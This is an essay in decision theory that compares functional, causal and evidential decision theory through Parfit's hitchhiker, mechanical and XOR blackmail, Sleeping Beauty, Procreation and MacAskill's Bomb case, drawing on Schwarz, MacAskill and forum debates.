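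The blogger Heighn claims in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that what kind of agent to be and what to do in a given case are the same question. Heighn's opponent, who writes as omnizoid, thinks FDT often answers the first question well and the second terribly. If the driver never erred, only agents who would pay would reach the city, and the disagreement would have no practical effect there. But if the driver is right 99% of the time, omnizoid can point to the one refuser in a hundred who also reaches the city and keeps her $1,000.

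### The argument from the value of information

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an evidential theorist violates this principle, because she would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B is full.

An evidential theorist in the desert may also be willing to pay not to know where she is. Suppose she had to decide whether to authorise the payment without knowing whether the driver had rescued her, and the driver chose whether to rescue her by predicting that blind decision. Authorising the payment would be good evidence that she was in the city. Its expected value would be −$10,990, against −$990,000 for refusing, so she would authorise it. If she could see where she was, she would refuse, and the driver would probably have left her to die. She should therefore be willing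 to pay up to $979,010 for a blindfold. A functional theorist would pay the driver with or without a blindfold, so she has no reason to buy one.

A causal theorist would not benefit from the blindfold either. She would refuse to pay even while wearing it, because authorising the payment could not cause the driver to have rescued her. The argument therefore counts against EDT but not CDT in this problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares direct it only at EDT.

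An evidential theorist could reply that the harm comes from the driver's prediction of what she would do after seeing the city, not from seeing it, and that the usual principle concerns information whose use nobody has predicted. This reply has some force, but it still leaves her paying not to know where she is. Yudkowsky and Soares regard information as a tool that an agent can always choose not to use. A functional theorist can still pay the driver after seeing the city, whereas an evidential theorist can pay only if something prevents her from seeing it.

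They say that functional theorists avoid the problem as a side effect of acting as they would have precommitted to act, so this argument depends on the one about precommitment. They think both arguments are persuasive because agents who follow FDT do better. They say they would plausibly recommend binding or blindfolding oneself if that were the way to gain more. They also say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good. Schwarz accepts that people who take one visible box usually end up richer, but he still calls their choice irrational.

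Whether FDT does better also depends on when one measures its performance. In a comment on a draft of MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski said that FDT should do well by expected utility "with respect to the prior for the decision problem under consideration". MacAskill replied with an example. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found evidence that he prefers hummus. If he goes by his prior, it seems he should choose avocado, which is absurd.

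But before he tastes anything, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich turns out to taste better, and under that policy he chooses hummus. Nobody stocked the sandwiches based on a prediction of his choice, so he gains nothing by ignoring what he has tasted. The hitchhiker's arrival is different because it depended on what she would do afterwards. A functional decision theorist therefore needs a rule for which facts to ignore.

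### Keeping or forgetting the arrival

The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* proposes such a rule. The rule uses a logical causal graph, in which arrows can start from logical facts, such as what an algorithm returns, as well as from physical events. In the hitchhiker's graph, one arrow runs from "my algorithm pays" to the driver's decision, and another from that decision to "I am in the city". The agent's arrival is therefore downstream of her choice, meaning that in her model it would change if her algorithm's output changed.

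The "do" operation in the formula for CDT can be defined in two ways. The first is to cut the arrows that lead into the act and then condition on the act. The second adds a step in between, where the agent forgets the values of everything downstream of the act. In ordinary causal graphs the two definitions give the same result, because everything downstream of an act is in the future and the agent can't have observed it yet. In a logical graph they can give different results, because the hitchhiker's arrival in the city is downstream of her decision to pay, but she observes it before she decides.

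If she takes her arrival as given, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. If she leaves her arrival out of the calculation, she recomputes the driver's decision for each output and gets the earlier totals of −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing, so she pays.

The post combines this choice with another, which is whether to cut the incoming arrows at all:

| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
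|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: cut, then condition. She refuses. | Option 2: cut, forget, then condition. She pays. |
| Leave incoming arrows | Option 3: condition only, as in EDT. She refuses. | Option 4: forget, then condition. She pays. |

An agent using option 1 or 3 could still pay if she had also resolved to follow whatever policy she would have committed to earlier. Only options 2 and 4 make her pay without such a resolution.

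The post's author is unsure whether option 2 or option 4 is better. Option 4 is closer to EDT because it leaves the incoming arrows in place, which lets the agent treat her act as evidence about whatever lies upstream of it. Option 2 prevents this by cutting those arrows. The author thinks option 4 is more likely to favour cooperating with distant agents whom one cannot affect but whose choices resemble one's own. The options also disagree about an agent who finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. If burning the money has no logical influence on whether she dies, she burns it under option 4 but not under option 2.

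The agent still knows that she is in the city, and she "forgets" her arrival only in her hypotheticals. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about the transparent boxes. He 

says the attractive alternative to taking both is to take one while knowing that they are transparent, rather than to believe that they are opaque.

She also keeps any fact that does not depend on the decision. If the cash machine charges a $5 fee, she includes it in the cost of paying, and MacAskill keeps the taste of the hummus. It is less clear whether she should keep facts she learned only by arriving, such as that the car did not break down. Whether it broke down does not depend on whether she would pay, but if she sets her arrival aside, she also loses her evidence that it didn't.

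### Working out which facts are downstream

This rule depends on having the right graph, and drawing the graph requires an account of what it means for one logical fact to cause another. *Operationalizing FDT* bases its account on conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once one knows the third, learning either gives no information about the other. In the desert, whether the agent's algorithm pays is evidence about whether she will reach the city, but it would add nothing if she already knew what the driver had decided.

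A graph whose arrows run from the algorithm to the driver's decision and then to the arrival fits this pattern, but so does a graph with both arrows reversed. In the reversed graph, the arrival is upstream of the agent's choice, so she would not forget it and would keep her $1,000. Whether she pays therefore depends on the direction of the arrows, which these three facts alone do not determine.

The post's author recognises the general problem but expects real graphs to contain enough other facts to resolve it. Suppose the driver sometimes misjudges people because she is tired. Her tiredness and the agent's algorithm both influence her decision but are independent of each other. If the arrow ran from the decision to the algorithm instead, tiredness would normally be correlated with what the algorithm does. Finding no such correlation would be evidence that the algorithm influences the decision.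 It is still unclear whether logical facts always have enough informative neighbours for this to work.

An agent also cannot test for independence among facts she already knows. Once she is certain of something, nothing else she learns can change its probability, so it will look independent of everything. The post considers three ways around this:

- **Rewinding a world model.** An agent with limited computing power needs probabilities for logical claims she has not yet settled. She could return to an earlier state of her model, or erase the arguments that made her certain, and check the dependencies from there. The author has no specific method for doing this.
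- **Using a logical inductor.** This is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. The agent could consult the probabilities from an earlier step, before it had settled the fact in question. But she would need a step at which she did not yet know the fact but already understood how it related to others.
- **Comparing arguments.** Two facts count as dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than the combined length of their separate shortest proofs, which means that the proofs share some structure. Since people often become confident without a proof, the author would extend this to heuristic arguments.

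The last proposal works even when the agent knows all the facts, so she doesn't have to be made artificially ignorant of any. The author still wants to check whether the resulting graphs match intuitions about logical causation. One reader objected that the measure seems to capture only positive dependence, whereas in probability one fact can also make another less likely. Another reader correctly replied that having a proof of one claim can never make a second claim harder to prove, but this doesn't explain how the measure would represent a fact that counts against another.

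For now, the author recommends drawing the graph by intuition and revising it until it matches the expected pattern of independence. A full formalisation would have to work without the initial guess.

### Updating and double counting

In the paper's final version of FDT, the agent also must never update on observations. The reason comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she may accept a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses *L* dollars if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she wins $2 on tails and loses *L* dollars on heads, so on average she profits only if *L* is below 2.

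Now suppose that on waking she updates by the self-indication assumption, which favours possibilities with more observers in her position. She raises the probability of tails to two thirds. If she also credits her choice with the winnings from both wakings, she will accept the bet whenever *L* is below 4, because (2/3) × $2 is then greater than (1/3) × *L*. This counts the second waking twice, so at *L* = 3 she would accept a bet that loses her an average of 50 cents per coin toss.

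An FDT agent runs the same risk, because she also credits her choice with the acts of every copy that makes it. She can avoid it by keeping her original probabilities and accounting for the copies only in the stakes of each bet. But if she never updates on observations, she never conditions on having reached the city, so the forgetting rule has no observation to remove. The rule would then matter mainly for logical facts she had established by reasoning.

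Under this remedy, the agent may still learn from logical arguments that she works through herself, but not from observations. She may change her mind after doing a sum in her head, but not after reading the same answer on a calculator. The author finds the remedy unattractive because this boundary seems arbitrary and ugly, but does not know whether a better one exists.

### Reasons for accepting the rule

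The author thinks a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason. Commitments could make a causal decision theorist pay the driver, but the author does not think commitments are the true reason to cooperate with a twin or take one box in Newcomb's problem.

One objection to causal decision theory (CDT) involves three simulated copies of a deterministic agent in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a button. Each press costs the agent $1, and she receives $1,000 if at least two copies press, so she gains $997 if all three do. An agent who follows CDT treats the other copies' choices as fixed. If she expects them not to press, pressing would only lose her $1, so she doesn't press, and neither do they.

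In a variant, the only cost is a $1 penalty if exactly one copy presses. Identical deterministic copies can never incur that penalty, but the causal theorist still won't press for fear of it. The author concedes that FDT also relies on impossible suppositions, and says only that these seem more reasonable in particular cases.

The author leaves open whether the hitchhiker should pay even after the rescue because of the logical counterfactual, or only because of a commitment. The forgetting rule cannot settle this question, since the author adopts it on the ground that an agent without commitments will not pay otherwise. Someone who thinks the rescued hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 can accept the same graph and choose option 1.

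## A blackmail letter already in hand

Under FDT, the agent who finds a full box and the hitchhiker who reaches the city each give up $1,000 they could keep, but both have been lucky. The agent in the mechanical blackmail problem has been unlucky, and under FDT she gives up far more. Yudkowsky and Soares take the problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and then publishes the information, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Only the agent can stop publication, by wiring the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. Because the blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter. The question is whether the agent should pay once the letter has arrived.

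Causal and evidential theorists pay because the program is already running, so they compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. A blackmailer who foresees this can safely threaten them. Before anyone forecasts their response, both would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent who learns that someone is about to steal its source code, which would let the thief work out how it responds to threats.

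A functional decision theorist refuses to pay. She compares two possible outputs of her decision procedure for the input "I have received the letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", a blackmailer who always predicts correctly sends no letter, and she loses nothing.

### How accurate the blackmailer must be

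Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes errs. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and suppose that she always threatens people who would pay. The expected values are:

- pay: −$1,000
- refuse: *e* × −$1,000,000

Refusing is better whenever *e* is below 0.001, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average, so the functional theorist refuses. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. That can't be right, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average.

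The threshold falls if the blackmailer also misses some of the people who would pay. If she threatens only half of them, paying costs $500 on average, and refusing is better only if *e* is below 0.05%. In general, a functional theorist refuses when refusers receive the letter less than a thousandth as often as payers do, because the demand is a thousandth of the damage.

This condition is much stricter than the one in the desert, where the driver only had to predict slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the blackmailer makes no forecast and threatens everyone. Refusing then costs at least $10,000 on average, so someone who follows FDT pays. FDT therefore does not always recommend refusing blackmail.

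### Refusing after the blackmailer has erred

If the blackmailer has an error rate of 0.09%, a functional decision theorist who holds the letter and knows she will refuse to pay can infer that the blackmailer predicted wrongly. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she should still refuse, because being the kind of agent who refuses is advantageous.

Suppose the blackmailer considers a million agents who would refuse and a million who would pay. About 900 of the refusers receive a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $900 million in total. All the payers receive one and lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. On average, the refusers therefore lose $100 less than the payers. But each of the 900 could have saved $999,000 by paying.

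The counterfactual also plays a different part here than it did with the boxes. In that case, the agent's choice fitted the full box she saw, and she considered the empty one only when assessing the option she rejected. With the letter, paying is the option that fits what she sees. Refusing looks better to her only because it goes with a world in which no letter came, and she can see that one did.

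The FDT agent also would not want to follow CDT for a day. In her hypotheticals, if her procedure made an exception and paid whenever a letter arrived, blackmailers would foresee this and threaten her more often. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in problems they consider fair, meaning that an agent who follows it would not want to replace it. But this conclusion relies on the same decision to leave the letter out of the calculation. If she conditioned on having received it, she would expect to save $999,000 by switching to CDT. FDT's stability therefore does not give her a separate reason to refuse to pay.

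### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein also devised XOR blackmail, in which a causal theorist refuses too. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor never errs, and she sends the agent a letter if and only if exactly one of the following holds:

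- the house has no termites, and the agent will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter

The letter states this rule. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail, because it isn't what people normally mean by the word. The predictor makes no threat, and in his version she says she didn't put the termites there.

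| Response to the letter | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| pay | no letter; she loses $1,000,000 | letter; she loses $1,000 |
| refuse | letter; she loses $1,000,000 | no letter; she loses nothing |

Let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The functional theorist calculates:

- pay: −*p* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000
- refuse: −*p* × $1,000,000

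Refusing is better by (1 − *p*) × $1,000. If the chance of termites is 10%, that comes to $900.

In XOR blackmail, the recipient's decision affects whether the letter comes but not whether her house has termites. Refusing means that the letter comes when the house is infested instead of when it is clean, so it saves her only the payment. In mechanical blackmail, keeping the letter away also prevents the harm, because the same program sends the letter and publishes the information.

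An evidential theorist pays because, once she has the letter, she could infer from paying that she has no termites and from refusing that she has them. A competent predictor who knows this can take money from her by sending her well-chosen good news. Before the letter arrives, however, she would pay up to (1 − *p*) × $1,000 to bind herself to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a much better test of EDT than the smoking lesion. Some evidential theorists escape the lesion problem with the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who knows her desires learns nothing more from her act. That doesn't help with the letter, because an EDT agent would pay even if she knew herself perfectly. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with David Lewis that EDT leads people to manage the news irrationally. But they deny that Newcomb's problem shows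 this, since FDT gives the same verdict as EDT there. FDT and EDT disagree in XOR blackmail.

Causal and functional theorists both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened had they paid. A causal theorist with termites would say that she would still have received the letter and still had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. In that scenario the letter is false and a predictor who never errs has erred. A functional theorist would say that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

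The functional theorist refuses to pay only because she leaves the letter out of her calculation. If she intervened on her output and then conditioned on having received the letter, the house would have no termites in the hypothetical where she pays, and would have them in the one where she refuses. She would therefore pay, as the evidential theorist does. She avoids this by applying the forgetting rule from the hitchhiker case, since the letter is downstream of her output and the termites are not. Someone who already accepts subjunctive dependence therefore has a reason not to update here, and the resulting act is one a causal theorist would also choose. The causal theorist doesn't need that reason, because she can take full account of the letter and still refuse, since paying has no effect on termites in her model.

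### What the agent can still choose

Schwarz objects to FDT's verdict, which is to refuse to pay, in a version of ordinary blackmail with a much smaller demand. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if made public, and she can keep it secret by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting how people react. The victim is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The functional theorist refuses because people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already received one, since escaping the threat altogether "isn't on the table".

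In October 2022 a commenter named James replied, correctly, that a functional theorist would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answered that he needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is highly but not perfectly reliable and FDT still requires refusal. Such a case exists for any demand, however small, because one can always imagine a lower error rate.

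Schwarz concedes that this is "not much of an objection". He thinks the victim would be insane to refuse, while Yudkowsky and Soares think she would be irrational to pay. Neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz also complains that FDT can require an agent to value an act by looking only at scenarios in which she does not perform it. With a perfect blackmailer, refusing has an expected value of zero under FDT because no letter arrives in that hypothetical, but without a letter she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz points out that, trivially, if the agent were to refuse, she would refuse, so a scenario in which she never refuses cannot describe what would happen if she did.

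When the blackmailer can err, the functional theorist considers some cases in which she receives the letter and refuses. At an error rate of 0.09%, she gives these cases only 0.09% of the weight, though the whole expected loss of $900 comes from them. Refusing beats paying because the other 99.91% of the weight goes to cases in which no letter arrives, so Schwarz's complaint still applies to the comparison between the two.

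The complaint also affects the formal case for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a representation theorem by James Joyce applies to their theory. Such theorems show that someone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, and decision theorists use them to justify maximising it. Schwarz doubts that Joyce's theorem can be easily adapted to FDT. One of its conditions seems to fail in the blackmail case, because if FDT recommended refusing, the agent would probably receive no letter and so would not refuse. He suspects that FDT's impossible suppositions break another condition.

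A functional theorist could answer that she is evaluating a response rather than a physical act. The response is whatever her decision procedure outputs when the input is "letter", and it can affect her even if she never makes it, because the blackmailer acts on a prediction of it. This explains why it is useful to be disposed to refuse, but not yet why someone should refuse once the letter has arrived anyway.

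The LessWrong commenter dxu tried to supply that explanation in a comment that a reader quoted under Schwarz's post in May 2020. According to dxu, Schwarz assumes that the person holding the letter is real, and so overlooks that some outcomes depend on things that never happen. In the problem, "you" have received a threat, but "you" could be the real agent or a hypothetical version of her whose response the blackmailer is trying to predict. On dxu's account, her decision settles which she is. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, but if she refuses, she is very likely a counterfactual version of herself in an extremely improbable world.

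Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he saw what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

If dxu's claim is meant literally, Schwarz has the stronger argument. In the example with a million refusers, all 900 who receive a letter are real, and each would be wrong to infer from her refusal that she probably isn't. That would change if the blackmailer's forecast involved a conscious simulation, as Neal imagines for near-perfect predictors, but the problem doesn't require one. If the claim is meant less literally, it restates the functional theorist's calculation from the agent's point of view. The restatement may be more vivid, but it gives someone who thinks the calculation leaves out the most important fact no new reason to accept it.

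### Whose losses to count

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents end up with more utility than agents that follow rival theories. Philosophers call this kind of argument "Why ain'cha rich?", after the question that one-boxers ask two-boxers who claim to be more rational. MacDermott and colleagues note that it can be used against both CDT and EDT when an agent would benefit from a binding precommitment.

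Schwarz is not sure that FDT agents end up with more. Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by the average utility one would expect an agent to attain if she faced the dilemma repeatedly. This measure doesn't specify when the dilemma begins. If it begins before the blackmailer makes her forecast, refusers lose an average of $900 and payers lose $1,000. If it begins when the letter arrives, refusers lose $1,000,000 and payers still lose $1,000.

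One commenter, artifax, argued in January 2019 that the second comparison is empty. If the blackmailer never errs, receiving the letter proves that the recipient won't follow FDT, so nobody follows FDT in that situation and loses. Schwarz replied that he had meant all his examples to involve predictors who can err. In those versions, a few functional theorists do receive letters.

He accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across the whole population, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory. He would rather ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that standard, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better.

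He does see some sense in counting the threats that an agent avoids, at least when she avoids them because of her own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should give an agent so that it scores the most utility over its lifetime. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a formula for a comparison of this kind in Newcomb's problem. The performance of a decision theory *d* is the average payoff that would result if one set the agent's theory to *d*:

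E(*U*(*d*)) = *x* × *p*(*A*(*d*) = 1) + *z* × (1 − *p*(*Y*(*d*) = 1)).

Here *x* is the $1,000 and *z* is the million. *A*(*d*) = 1 means that the agent takes both boxes under theory *d*, and *Y*(*d*) = 1 means that the predictor expects her to. If the agent's theory entirely determines the prediction, a theory that always recommends one box scores $1,000,000 and one that always recommends both scores $1,000. If her theory has no effect on the prediction, the second term is the same for every theory, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 more than taking one.

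The same reasoning applies to blackmail. The agent's theory can affect whether the letter comes only if she held it before the forecast. If she adopts a theory on opening the letter, one that tells her to pay leaves her $999,000 better off than one that tells her to refuse. Both sides can therefore use the formula, but they will disagree about when to imagine setting the agent's theory.

Schwarz suggests that an engineer who wants an agent that blackmailers leave alone could change what the agent cares about instead of using FDT. Suppose a CDT agent is so proud that bringing the blackmailer down with her, rather than submitting, is worth more than $999,000 to her. She will refuse to pay, for ordinary causal reasons, and blackmailers who know this have no reason to threaten her. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. This agent would still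 take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

James objected that this gives up the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategies. As in the hitchhiker's case, the dollar figures already include everything the agent cares about, so a proud agent faces a different problem. The objection is fair if the question is what someone with given goals should do. It is weaker against Schwarz's point that the practical advantages of refusing blackmail do not alone show that FDT is correct, since agents can get those advantages in another way.

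### Which problems are fair

Because someone could always punish agents for following a particular theory, Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that dilemma. They say FDT appears to be superior in all of these, and that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse than a rival theory.

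Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, however, and they describe an obstacle to finding one. In their example, someone keeps a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while agents who follow other theories may win. The game seems to treat her unfairly, even though the punishment depends only on what each player does. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with that of a causal theorist who has to act differently from a copy of herself. But they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem.

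Mechanical blackmail is also a problem for the definition. An agent who never receives a letter makes no choice about paying, so her good result depends on what she would have done if she had received one. The draft that Schwarz refereed allowed for this by referring to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior".

Schwarz's main worry is about the word "depends". If it refers to evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT, and evidential theorists will say this is the right standard. Causal theorists will say Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent has no control over. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do achieve more over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. So he thinks the claim that FDT wins in fair problems can't persuade anyone who doesn't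 already accept FDT's account of dependence.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one. This time, a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take one. Everyone takes both boxes here. Those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would have taken two get $1,001,000. Schwarz does not see why this should count as less fair than the original, in which the demon favours agents with the opposite disposition.

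Yudkowsky and Soares have grounds for distinguishing Newcomb's Revenge from the original problem. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge rewards behaviour in a different dilemma, and they say that no theory is safe from that. An agent in the original problem can get the million by predictably taking one of the options in front of her, whereas neither option would help in Newcomb's Revenge. But this distinction doesn't show that one-boxers will be richer over a lifetime, which depends on how often they meet each kind of demon. A commenter argued in April 2023 that people frequently reward those they judge trustworthy, and that few behave like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, morality and their reputations. If so, many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem may give a causal theorist enough reason to cooperate.

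### Setting aside one's own existence

In Schwarz's Procreation case, the agent sets aside the fact that she exists. She is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would much rather have a miserable life than none.

A functional theorist deciding whether to have a child reasons that if FDT recommended against it, there is a significant probability, *r*, that her father would have had no children and she would not exist. Suppose that a good life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 60 and never existing 0. Having the child would make her miserable, so it is worth 60. Remaining childless is worth (1 − *r*) × 100, so she has the child whenever *r* is above 0.4. If she conditioned on the fact that she exists, she would compare 60 with 100 and remain childless,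 as a causal theorist does.

Schwarz uses the case to show that an FDT agent considers more than the consequences of her own dispositions. The agent supposes that FDT in general gives a different recommendation, which would change her father's choice as well as hers. An engineer building her can't change her father's choice. So even someone who judges decision theories by lifetime results has a reason to make her a causal decision theorist in this situation.

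Some of Schwarz's readers thought the case was impossible. James pointed out that the father's existence did not depend on his choice as his daughter's depends on hers, so he had no such reason to have a child. If the grandfather also followed FDT, the same question arises about him. As artifax argued, the chain has to begin with someone who had no such reason and would have remained childless. Schwarz answered that the daughter only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, though he may not have. That removes the paradox but weakens the case as an objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim about fair problems covers only agents with accurate beliefs.

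Another commenter objected in January 2022 that the case gives the two agents different problems, because the functional theorist's father shares her decision theory and the causal theorist's father does not. If each father followed his daughter's theory, a causal theorist's father would probably have had no children, and she would never have been born. Functional theorists do better on average across everyone who might have lived, because a miserable life is worth more to them than a small chance of a good one. Causal theorists do better among the people who actually face the choice. The blackmail letter produced the same split, although counting people who were never born among the losers is much stranger than counting people who never received a letter among the winners.

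## A bomb in plain sight

A functional decision theorist who refuses blackmail may lose a great deal of money if the blackmailer makes a mistake. MacAskill devised a case called Bomb in which she may die. She faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb that will go off if she takes that box, burning her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

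A predictor who died long ago decided what to put in Left by simulating the agent to see which box it would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and nothing if she predicted that it would take Left. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She also left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

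The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and knows that she will never meet anyone else or face another choice that someone has predicted, so she can't justify taking Left as a way to protect her reputation or influence later predictions. Causal and evidential theorists take Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, which he considers much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

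### The two calculations

Suppose that the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb and reading the note. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. For a functional theorist, the expected values are:

- take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × −*D*, because the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves Left empty
- take Right: −$100, to within a tiny fraction of a cent

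Taking Left is better whenever *D* is below $10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion dollars). If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, the expected cost of taking Left is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

Now suppose that she takes the bomb and the note into account:

- take Left: −*D*
- take Right: −$100

Taking Right is better for anyone who would pay $100 to stay alive.

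The prior calculation follows the same rule as in mechanical blackmail. As with the letter, FDT recommends a choice that doesn't fit what the agent sees.

A commenter on Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) suggested that some readers may regard such a death as infinitely bad. *D* is then infinite, and under FDT they should also take Right. But someone with those values would have to turn down any sum of money if accepting it even slightly raised the risk of such a death, which few people do.

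Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's critique, imagined a button that pays $100 to whoever presses it but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The reader thinks most people wouldn't press it, which suggests that tiny chances of a horrible death distort people's judgement whatever decision theory they hold. The reader proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, in which case FDT would recommend Left whenever the error rate was below 10%. At an error rate of 1%, before the agent knows where the fine is, taking Left costs her $10 on average, compared with $100 for taking Right. Once she knows that the fine is in Left, taking Left costs her $900 more than taking Right. She still knowingly chooses the worse outcome, so the objection does not depend entirely on the horror of the bomb.

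### What the predictor showed the simulation

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw when it chose. Dai pointed out in a comment that FDT's verdict depends on this. The agent needs a response to seeing a bomb in Left and a response to seeing Left empty, so she has four possible rules:

| If Left holds a bomb | If Left is empty | Result if the simulation saw Left empty | Result if the simulation saw a bomb |
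|---|---|---|---|
| take Right | take Left | pays $100 with probability 10⁻²⁴ | almost certainly pays $100 |
| take Left | take Left | dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ | dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ |
| take Right | take Right | pays $100 | pays $100 |
| take Left | take Right | almost certainly dies | almost certainly pays $100, and otherwise dies |

If the predictor simulated the agent seeing Left empty, the best rule is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The forecast then depends on how she responds to an empty box, and changing her response to a bomb would not change it. A functional theorist who sees the bomb therefore concludes that the predictor has erred, takes Right and pays the $100. If the predictor simulated her seeing a bomb, the forecast depends on her response to a bomb, and the calculation that favours Left applies.

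The error rate does not settle which version MacAskill meant. Suppose an agent follows the sensible rule, and the predictor forecasts only which box she will end up taking. If the forecast is Left, the predictor leaves Left empty and the agent takes it. If the forecast is Right, the predictor puts a bomb in Left and the agent takes Right. Either forecast comes true, so a predictor who never errs could choose whether to plant the bomb. The opposite problem arose with the visible boxes, where an agent could make every forecast false.

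The note causes a similar difficulty. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) supposed that the agent might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right. She can take Left or Right in each case, which gives eight possible rules. She might follow a rule of doing the opposite of whatever a note predicts, and a predictor who always left an honest note would then always be wrong about her. If the error rate has to hold for every possible agent, the predictor must almost never leave an honest note. On the commenter's assumptions, the best rule is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note says that Left holds a bomb. MacAskill could answer that the error rate need only hold for the agent in his story.

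Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrote the case to remove these ambiguities. In his version, Bomb\*, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, the error rate applies to that forecast, and there is no mention of a simulation. He replaces the fee with a glitter bomb in Right that would take the agent hours to clean up. Under FDT, she should take Left, unless she would rather do the cleaning than accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death.

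So the ambiguity in the original case does not protect FDT from MacAskill's objection. Yudkowsky and Soares removed the same ambiguity from the problem with two visible boxes. Someone who accepts their version as a fair test of CDT has no good reason to reject Bomb\* as a test of FDT.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill uses Bomb to show that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in and how much utility each act would give her should choose the act that gives her the most utility. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

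He anticipates the reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that people assign probability one to any proposition that is part of their evidence. He adds that one could state a similar principle for agents who are almost certain. This seems right, since a one-in-a-million chance that the bomb was fake would hardly change the agent's reason to take Right.

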